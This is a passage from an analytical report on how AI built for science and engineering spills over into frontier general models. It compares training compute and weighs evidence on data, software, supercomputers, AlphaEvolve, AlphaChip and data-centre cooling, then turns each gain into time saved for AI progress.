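None of these protein, DNA or weather studies reports a result that changed how frontier models are trained, though frontier developers might not announce it if one had. A stronger candidate is a 2021 study in which Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play the game Hex on boards of several sizes. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute as its rival could match the rival's strength with about a fifteenth of the searching during play. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists this study among those that found power laws.

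Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 make the same trade in the other direction, using more compute on each answer instead of on a larger pretraining run. It is unclear whether Jones's study influenced them. The study estimated how much of one kind of compute could replace the other, but builders of Go and poker programs already knew that searching during play made a program much stronger. Without the work on Hex, reasoning models would probably have arrived only slightly later.

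### How far apart the sizes are

DeepMind published the chips and training times for AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, so their training compute can be estimated. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 64 TPU v3 chips, each capable of 123 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of top speed, that comes to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The table makes the same assumption for GraphCast, which may greatly overstate its compute, because GraphCast used only 1% of a chip's top speed in Yu's tests, while Aurora used 37%. The ESM3 figures are the developers' own. For Evo 2, the table applies the 6 × N × D rule to 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

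The last column compares each domain model with a large general model from around the same time. The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the other two come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra used | General model of the time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | about 90 million | 3 × 10^21 | 330,000 times as much | GPT-3: 100 times as much |
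| GraphCast (2022) | 36.7 million | 9 × 10^21 | 110,000 times as much | PaLM: 280 times as much |
| ESM3 (2024) | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 900 times as much | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 45 times as much |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 450 times as much | Grok-3: 210 times as much |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | not published | nearly 10^27 | — | — |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI calls a compute estimate "confident" if it is right to within a factor of three, and some of its estimates could be off by a factor of 30. Even with an error that large, AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast would have used thousands of times less compute than GPT-6 Astra.

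Only the few companies that have attempted a training run of 10^27 FLOP know what goes wrong in one. A biology lab training at 10^24 FLOP is working at a scale that language developers had already reached by 2022. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, reached roughly the scale of GPT-3 three years after GPT-3. So knowledge about scale now passes mainly from general AI to science, though ideas that work at any size can still go the other way, as Muon did from its three-second contest runs.

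The compute gap between protein language models and frontier language models is probably not closing. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest protein language models has grown 3.7 times a year since 2021, with wide uncertainty, compared with about five times a year for frontier language models. In its 2026 survey of biology models, Epoch AI says data is a tighter limit than compute.

A rough calculation shows how tight that limit is for proteins. Public databases held about seven billion distinct protein sequences in early 2024. Assuming an average of 250 amino acids each, they contain 1.75 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 19 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 92 billion parameters, which would take about 10^24 FLOP to train. ESM3 is already about that size. The ratio comes from language models and may not hold for proteins, but a frontier-sized protein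 run would still have to repeat the same data many times.

Evo 2 trained on more than five times as many DNA tokens as that estimate for protein, and the number of sequences in GenBank, a large public DNA database, grew by 31% in a year. If a pause on general AI led frontier developers to move money into biology, DNA would be one of the few kinds of biological data plentiful enough for a frontier-sized training run, which could teach their engineers about scale.

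## Scientific data, software and public computers

Besides ideas, general and domain models could share data, software and large computers, and AI for science adds to all three.

### Chess, puzzles and science problems

In the interview with Albergotti, Hassabis said that developers could add ten million games of chess to a general model's training data, but they would want it to get good at chess without getting worse at language. He said that extra mathematics or code sometimes improves general reasoning too. Specialised data might "raise all the boats", or it might weaken the model's other abilities. If it did weaken them, it could be better to let the model call a separate chess program.

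*ChessArena* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on chess. The model improved at AIME mathematics and logic puzzles, and its scores on other tests held up. Adding chess to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code made models better at one set of programming problems, but could make them slightly worse at AIME. Training a model to copy chess examples may also have lowered its scores on other coding tests. These effects are small and mixed.

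In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved little at the games but did 21.8% better at algebra.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The table shows how many percentage points it gained on tests in each field.

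| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems were all of one type, in which the model has to work out who is lying. They improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out that knowledge. If so, science problems are easy to replace, because a computer can generate logic puzzles in any quantity. The gains would also be smaller for a frontier model, which has already had plenty of reinforcement learning.

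The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, compared with 77.8% and 25.4% when the order was reversed.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two larger models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy. After training, Qwen used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), although about 13% of its answers used one that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the model before training. On this account, a strategy that works in mathematics becomes more common elsewhere, which helps on tasks it suits and hurts on tasks that need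 a different one. That would explain why mathematics training in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) improved puzzle-solving but often lowered coding scores.

### Code and mathematics in pretraining

Developers of general models use code more than any other specialised data. It typically makes up 10 to 30% of a general model's pretraining data, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that a share of 15 to 25% was best for reasoning in ordinary language.

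In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared four versions of each model: one with no further training, one trained on code, one on ordinary text and one on half of each. One of the two versions trained on code did best on 64% of the language tasks and 86% of the tasks in mathematics and understanding code. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the evidence for language tasks is modest. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, which suggests that the models benefited from seeing a problem laid out in steps.

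Zhao and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on mixtures drawn from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, with and without "pure" code, meaning programs stripped of comments and explanations. Contrary to the usual view of code, the models trained on pure code scored 14% lower on average in mathematics. Their scores fell 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but hardly changed on easy word problems. Adding mathematics data raised scores on competitive programming by 37% but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what code does.

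However, every model saw the same number of tokens, so removing code made room for more of everything else, including mathematics. If code made up 20% of the mixture, removing it would give the model 25% more mathematics. The experiment therefore shows how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. A developer that is running out of good text, as Hassabis said the industry was, could add specialised data without removing anything else, though training would take more computing time.

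Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains others saw from code to documents that mix code with explanation. They didn't test this directly, because they kept such documents in every mixture. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) offers some support. Its cleaned-up mathematics pages improved a model's coding more than rival mathematics datasets did, and the team put this down to the code snippets left in about 4.3 million samples.

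Scientists write many documents of this kind, such as notebooks that mix calculations with explanation. Their working notes may therefore help general models more than the datasets they build for domain models. But they would write the notes even if no one were building AI for science.

### Medicine and biology

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of scientific data in *TheBioCollection*. They took a 16-billion-parameter language model pretrained without a biology corpus and trained two copies on the same web pages and scientific papers. They also trained one copy on 52.6 billion tokens about molecules, proteins, DNA and cells, which they had converted from databases into text.

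The papers and web pages alone raised the biology score from 0.223 to 0.385. Adding the databases raised it by a smaller amount, to 0.499, while the average over five general tests fell from 69.9 to 69.0. The largest drop was 2.1 points on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects. Each version was trained once, so small differences could be chance, but all five scores fell.

Fine-tuning on medical data can lower a model's general scores much more. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. Four of the six then had a lower average score across three general tests. Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, fell 10.9 points to 42.7. Most of the loss came from a test of following exact instructions, such as a word limit. The other two models improved mainly because the scoring program could read their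 answers more easily. Google's medical model, MedGemma, scored 1.9 points below the general model it was built from.

Some of this damage comes from the training method. Apertus lost about a third less on the instruction test when a different model wrote the medical answers it learned from. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on German medical web pages and then blended the new weights with the original ones. They found no severe forgetting and, in several cases, small gains on general tests, though the additional German training may account for part of those gains. Only two of the eight models improved on HealthBench, a medical test. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used the same blending approach and reports that its medical models beat the originals on general tests.

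Larger models also seem to forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports this for Qwen's code and mathematics models, where forgetting was low to moderate. A frontier developer could therefore probably add medical or biological data without its model losing much ability elsewhere, but none of these experiments suggests that the added data would make the model much better at anything else.

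### Protein structures and weather records

Little of the data behind AlphaFold and GraphCast is used to train language models. Zhao and colleagues sorted their corpus into seven categories: web pages, code, code mixed with text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. None was for proteins or weather. Developers of closed models don't publish their training mixtures and may include more of this kind of data.

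Weather data is plentiful but of little use for training language models. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of weather, with a state every six hours and about 236 million numbers in each. That comes to roughly 13 trillion numbers, more than the number of tokens in Zhao's whole corpus. A model learns very little about language from a list of air pressures, and a language model can get forecasts by calling a weather model.

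Seo and colleagues included protein structures as descriptions in words, such as which parts of a protein form helices. AlphaFold's predictions have been more useful to other domain models. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *A new golden age of discovery* that DeepMind trained AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, on more than 100 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

### Software for training on many chips

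Baidu's speech group helped spread a method for training on many chips at once. Each chip processes its own share of the examples and calculates its own changes to the weights. Before the next step, every chip needs the average of all these changes.

The simple way is to send everything to one chip, which calculates the average and sends it back. If each of N chips has K gigabytes of changes, the central chip has to receive (N − 1) × K gigabytes and then send out as much again. Ring all-reduce arranges the chips in a circle and cuts the changes into N pieces. Each chip passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 steps the sums are complete, and another N − 1 steps carry them round to everyone. Each chip sends only

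2 × (N − 1)/N × K

gigabytes, which is always less than 2K. With 1,000 chips and one gigabyte of changes, the central chip would have to receive 999 gigabytes, while a chip in the ring sends about two.

Baidu published its code in February 2017, and Uber built a popular tool called Horovod on the same method later that year. Work on a narrow task had clearly helped spread software that general developers could use. But Baidu had taken the method from supercomputing, where Patarasuk and Yuan had described it in 2009, and NVIDIA was already using rings to connect chips within a single machine in 2016. Without Baidu, general AI developers would probably have had the method at most a few months later. The method originally came from scientific computing, where researchers had developed such methods for computers that ran physics simulations.

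### Shared tools for AI research

DeepMind's science teams use JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing, and several libraries that DeepMind built on top of it. AlphaFold 2 used Haiku, a library for writing neural networks. GraphCast used Haiku and Jraph, a library for graph networks. General models use some of the same software. Google trained the first Gemini models with JAX, and the code that xAI released with its Grok-1 language model in 2024 uses Haiku.

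That overlap doesn't make the libraries a product of protein science. DeepMind wrote Haiku for all its researchers, and in 2023 it began recommending Flax, another Google library, for new projects. Jraph is the most specialised of these tools, and ordinary language models don't need it. Science teams must have helped other users by finding bugs and asking for features, but Google's language teams also used JAX heavily and would have found most of the same problems.

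Scientific AI and general AI only partly use the same chips. Hassabis told Albergotti that Google's TPUs are especially good for training large models whose design is settled, while DeepMind's science work often uses GPUs because its designs are still changing. But AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast were trained on TPUs.

In biology, software has mostly come from language modelling:

- Meta's protein language models grew out of fairseq, a toolkit that Meta had written for tasks such as translation.
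- The Arc Institute, a research non-profit, and its partners trained Evo 2 with software adapted from GPT-NeoX, which volunteers had written to train open language models.
- NVIDIA's biology toolkit, BioNeMo, builds on Megatron, the company's code for training very large language models.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed4Science, launched in 2023, is a partial exception. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory wanted to train models on long stretches of DNA, so Microsoft improved support for long sequences in software also used to train language models. Language model developers already wanted longer sequences, and several groups were working on them at the time, so the delay in the formula for counterfactual effect is again small.

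### Supercomputers for science

Governments buy supercomputers mainly to simulate things such as the climate and nuclear weapons, and some of that money has gone into chips that AI now uses. In November 2014 the US Department of Energy announced $325 million for two machines, Summit and Sierra, built around NVIDIA chips and NVLink, a new fast link between chips. In 2017 it gave six companies, including NVIDIA and AMD, $258 million for research towards the next generation of supercomputers. NVLink now connects the chips in NVIDIA's AI servers. NVIDIA was already selling an AI computer with NVLink in 2016, two years before Summit opened, so AI customers were paying for the technology too.

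Researchers have also used these public machines to train general language models. The table compares their training compute, estimated with the 6 × N × D rule from the last section, to GPT-6 Astra's.

| Machine | Language model | Chips used | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters (2022) | 384 | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | 2,600 times as much |
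| Summit, US | RedPajama-INCITE, 7 billion (2023) | 3,072 | 1 trillion | 4 × 10^22 | 24,000 times as much |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | EuroLLM, 9 billion (2024) | 400 | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 4,600 times as much |
| Alps, Switzerland | Apertus, 70 billion (2025) | 4,096 | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 160 times as much |

Apertus is the largest of these runs, but it isn't close to the frontier in ability. In tests by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, it scored 43.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Google's much smaller Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 65.3%. The scoring program couldn't read 14% of Apertus's answers, but even if half of those had been right, Apertus would have scored only about 50%.

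Frontier, the US machine that succeeded Summit, could have supported a much larger run. In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used about 8% of its chips to measure how quickly it could train a trillion-parameter model, but they didn't finish training one. These projects have mainly given universities and smaller countries models they can inspect and adapt, and taught people to build them.

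### Ai2's open models

Money for science can pay for general AI. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. NVIDIA added $77 million in support. The project is meant to give scientists open AI models, but the models are general. Ai2's Olmo models write code and answer ordinary questions, and protein biologists and lawyers would use them in much the same way.

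Ai2 released Olmo 3 three months after the award. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly six trillion tokens. The training took about 10^24 FLOP, close to what the protein model ESM3 used. Unlike most companies, Ai2 publishes the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model, so any developer can learn from them, including one that wants to build a stronger general model. Olmo 3 is too small for frontier developers to learn much about scale from it, but they could still copy an improvement in data or training.

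Some of the benefit does reach science. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built one of their medical models on OLMo 2, and Seo and colleagues trained their biology model partly on scientific PDFs that Ai2's software had converted into text.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme of this kind is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a single system that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

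*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several federal agencies were contributing to the programme. By October 2026 the programme had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The newest awards included twelve larger "Phase II" projects worth a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

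A project that spent all $13 million on renting chips at an assumed $2 an hour would get about 6.6 million chip-hours. Apertus needed around 4.4 million chip-hours, by the rough method used earlier for AlphaFold. One award could therefore pay for a respectable general model, but not one near the frontier.

Companies have also contributed a lot. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors to the programme's consortium. These contributions bring general AI into science. In return, the companies gain expert users who can show them where their models fail, and perhaps a lasting customer in the national laboratories. Feedback from these experts could improve general models, though the companies already have millions of other users.

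Hardware is a more direct route to spillover. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for Argonne. NVIDIA said that researchers would use it to train frontier models for open science. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, Solstice would take about 116 days to do 10^27 FLOP, which is slightly more computation than GPT-6 Astra's training run used. No other public machine discussed here comes close. The chips would work equally well for training a chatbot, so only the rules on who may use Solstice, and for what, would keep it to science.

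How much Genesis adds to general AI also depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. The programme would add little if its funds came from existing AI projects, but it would add new AI capacity if they came from telescopes or laboratory grants. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The leading companies can train at this scale on their own machines, so Solstice would make the most difference to groups that can't, such as universities and the national laboratories.

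## AI that designs chips, code and materials for AI

An AI system that designs cheaper chips or reduces the electricity that data centres waste can speed up frontier models even if its own design has nothing in common with theirs. These improvements help without being adapted, whereas somebody must adapt ideas, data and software before general AI can benefit from them.

The gain comes through the developer's budget. What a training run achieves depends roughly on

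effective compute = money × operations per dollar × efficiency of the training method.

Better chips and cheaper electricity buy more operations per dollar, and better algorithms make better use of each operation. Either way, the same money trains a stronger model. If that model helps to design the next chip or algorithm, one improvement contributes to the next.

### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

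AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, writes and improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
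2. A Gemini model suggests a change to the code. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the suggestions, and the stronger 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
3. The system runs the changed program on easy tests, and on harder ones if it does well.
4. It stores the program with its scores. The database favours high scorers but also keeps unusual programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

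Language models make mistakes in code, but this method scores each suggestion, so a bad one just gets a low score. The method therefore works where a computer can do the scoring, which excludes most laboratory science.

One of its first uses was assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. For each job and machine, let c be the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve arrived at the rule

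score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of both scores −3. If the job would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, the score is −5.8, because the machine would be left with memory that few jobs could use. Google has applied this rule across all its data centres, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity.

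AlphaEvolve was also used to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The chip can't hold the tables all at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on many details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even if it took no time at all, training would be only about another 4% shorter.

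The work also took days, while Novikov and colleagues report that the old way took "several months" of engineering. Google DeepMind puts the old way at weeks in its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a chip was less impressive. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software also found them at a later stage.

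### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, says engineers now regularly use the system to help design the next generation of TPUs. Google has built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits directly into those chips, a design that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist for AI, called counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in a chip's fastest memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Google gives no figure for what either improvement saves.

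Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its biggest transformers, a far larger gain than Google got with Gemini. Google's specialists had already spent years tuning Gemini's code, so there was probably less left to improve. Meta has a similar system, KernelEvolve, for its own mix of AI chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made kernels for real workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours.

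None of these tools is a model specialized for one domain. AlphaEvolve is a search procedure built around Gemini, and its users have also applied it to geometry problems, delivery routes and DNA sequencing. Google opened it to all its cloud customers in July (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

AlphaEvolve owes something to work on mathematics. Its predecessor, FunSearch, combined a language model with evolutionary search in 2023 to find new mathematical objects. But other researchers were already combining the two, for example to control simulated robots, so the idea would probably have reached AI engineering soon even without FunSearch.

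### AlphaTensor and faster multiplication

AlphaTensor was a domain model that DeepMind built in 2022 by adapting AlphaZero to a game. Each move in the game uses one multiplication, and the aim is to multiply two tables of numbers in as few moves as possible. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

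AlphaEvolve then found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, and improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in all. A general system thus beat AlphaTensor, which was built for this task, much as simpler designs have caught up with specialised ones in protein folding.

Multiplying tables of numbers is most of the work in a neural network, as Hassabis pointed out when he compared the discovery of the 48-step method to AlphaGo's most famous move. Gemini's speedup came from a kernel that does the same mathematics as before but cuts up the tables differently, not from the new method. The 48-step method would be a poor choice for training anyway, because neural networks use ordinary numbers, and each of its complex multiplications takes at least three ordinary ones.

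### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

AlphaChip is the clearest case of a domain model that works on an input to AI. A chip contains large blocks, many of them memory, and a great many tiny logic cells. AlphaChip places the large blocks on a grid one at a time, and other software places the cells. AlphaChip then receives a reward for short wires and a penalty for crowding. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this to learning a board game. AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPUs and then lays out new ones in hours, a job that takes people weeks or months.

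Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in its successor, Trillium. Axion, a general-purpose Google processor, has seven. AlphaChip's layouts for the v5e had wires 3.2% shorter than those of human experts, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip*. Shorter wires can make a chip faster and save power, but nobody outside Google can tell how much the layouts reduced the company's computing costs.

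Critics doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods at all. DeepMind's case rests on a 2021 paper in *Nature*. In early 2023 a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tested the published code and got worse results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who had worked on AlphaChip, replied that the test was unfair:

- The critics skipped pretraining, which the reply likens to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go.
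- They used 26 programs to gather experience, where the *Nature* paper had used 512, and half as many GPUs.
- They stopped training too early on several designs.
- Their test chips used older manufacturing processes than Google's.

*Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, adding an addendum in September 2024.

The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), then reran the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised. They used Google's own pretrained model, ten times as many experience-gathering programs as before and twice the recommended training. They also added designs for a more modern manufacturing process. They mainly compared Google's method with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes steadily less likely to accept changes that make it worse.

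Annealing gave shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine test cases, while AlphaChip gave better signal timing in six. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and a commercial tool fewer than three. The commercial tool also gave the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases. Pretraining helped AlphaChip finish a large design that it couldn't learn from scratch, but it saved little time on smaller ones. As of November 2025, the critics knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by an outside group.

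The new tests address most of DeepMind's objections. They still used half as many experience-gathering programs as the *Nature* paper, though Cheng and colleagues cite Google's work to argue that this only makes training slower. Google's internal version may also be better than the public one. Neither side is neutral, since DeepMind is defending its own method, and Cheng and Kahng had built RePlAce, one of the methods the *Nature* paper reported beating.

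Google's engineers are unlikely to put bad layouts into a product worth billions, so AlphaChip's layouts must be good enough. But the TPUs might have been just as good without it. Goldie and colleagues report that in a blind test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, leaving out ties. Licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison, and the commercial tools have had years to improve since then. If the critics are right about today's tools, the delay in the formula for counterfactual effect is now close to zero.

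### Cooling data centres

DeepMind's work on cooling is older and less controversial. It trained neural networks, which are also domain models, on sensor readings from Google's data centres to predict how the settings of pumps, fans and chillers would affect energy use. In 2016 it reported cutting the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, which reduced the total overhead (all the electricity that doesn't reach the computers) by 15%. Two years later the system was directly controlling the cooling at several sites and saving around 30% on average.

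The savings are a small share of a site's total power, because the overhead was already small. Suppose a site draws 1.12 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, about Google's average in 2016. Cutting the 0.12 watts of overhead by 15% brings the total to 1.102 watts, so the same power supply could run about 1.6% more computers. That gain matters much more to a developer short of electricity than to one short of chips.

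### From a percentage to days of progress

To turn such savings into time, one needs to know how fast frontier AI improves anyway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the main estimates. The compute in large training runs grows 4 to 5 times a year, and algorithms get about 3 times as efficient. With 4.5 for compute, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year. A one-off gain is then worth

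months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(13.5).

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the same chips can do 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as much training in the same time. With effective training compute growing 13.5 times a year, that gain equals 12 × ln(1.0101) / ln(13.5) = 0.046 months of progress, or about 1.4 days. Some estimates put algorithmic progress as high as 10 times a year, which would reduce the gain to about one day.

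The table does the same for the other tools, and generously assumes that the whole gain goes into training frontier models.

| Tool | Rests on | Reported gain | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | General model | 0.7% more usable capacity | 1 day |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | General model | 1% less training time | 1.4 days |
| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | General model | Training twice as fast | 3 months, if a frontier developer could match it |
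| KernelEvolve | General model | Kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Depends on the kernels' share of training |
| Cooling | Domain model | 15% less overhead | 2 days |
| AlphaChip | Domain model | Wires 3.2% shorter on one TPU | Unknown |
| AlphaTensor | Domain model | Fewer multiplications | Probably nothing |

A month of progress would take a gain of about 24%. None of Google's published savings comes near that, although ten improvements a year as large as the one to Gemini's kernel would add up to two weeks of progress. The table also leaves out the engineers' time. Kernel experts could have found some of these gains, so the larger benefit may be that they can now spend the weeks or months it would have taken them on something else.

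### Materials

AI-designed materials could help AI through better transistors, memory or cooling, but there is no well-documented case of an AI chip using one. Most of GNoME's crystals are still predictions, and Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants AI to run materials experiments, is young.

The slow part comes after a material is discovered, when somebody has to make it, show that it survives the other steps of chip production and then produce it reliably in a factory. Chipmakers were studying hafnium-based insulators for transistors in the 1990s, and Intel first sold processors that used them in 2007. A better kernel, by contrast, can be deployed across data centres within weeks.

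AI has moved closer to hardware by speeding up simulations. According to Google DeepMind, the start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a roughly fourfold speedup in the specialised models it uses to estimate the forces between atoms. In both cases a general model improved a specialised tool, the reverse of the effect this report examines.

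### When a gain feeds on itself

A saving of a day or two matters more if it helps to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues work out when that would make progress speed up without any more people or chips. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, C the capability of AI systems, and Ȧ the rate at which researchers add to A. Write e(X,Y) for the percentage by which X rises when Y rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

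e(Ȧ,A) + e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A) > 1.

The first term measures how much easier or harder past discoveries make new ones. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The threshold is 1 because at that value doubling A also doubles Ȧ, so algorithms keep improving by the same percentage each year. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles Ȧ, so the percentage rises.

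Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.2 and e(C,A) is 1.2. If making AI 1% more capable speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless developers add people or chips. If it speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the total is 1.16 and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, so the loop sustains itself only if each point makes AI research about 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI makes them about four times as fast, which is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overrate how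 much AI helps them. But 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is rising.

They also split capability into C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, and C₂, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only C₁ enters the condition. They call C₁ "narrow", although it includes the programming skill of general models like Claude.

AlphaFold and GraphCast fall under C₂. Predicting protein structures or weather doesn't lead to better training algorithms, so e(Ȧ,C) is practically zero for these models, however accurate they become. They could still contribute if their income pays for more chips or data for general AI. Cunningham and colleagues add separate terms for that route and expect it to work more slowly.

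AlphaChip and the cooling networks lower the cost of compute, whereas the basic condition holds compute fixed. They help general AI progress, but they don't improve when frontier models do. A better Gemini, for example, doesn't make AlphaChip better at placing blocks. AlphaEvolve does create a feedback loop, because it works better with a better language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, did not benefit from larger models.

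AlphaChip's lead developers, Goldie and Mirhoseini, now run Ricursive Intelligence. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the company aims to build AI that designs better AI chips in less time.

Even when AI speeds up its own training, the gains can run out. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's top speed can at most double in speed, and once AI has sped up the easy parts of training, the remaining parts limit how fast it can go. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts and stall unless AI also learns to improve the harder parts.

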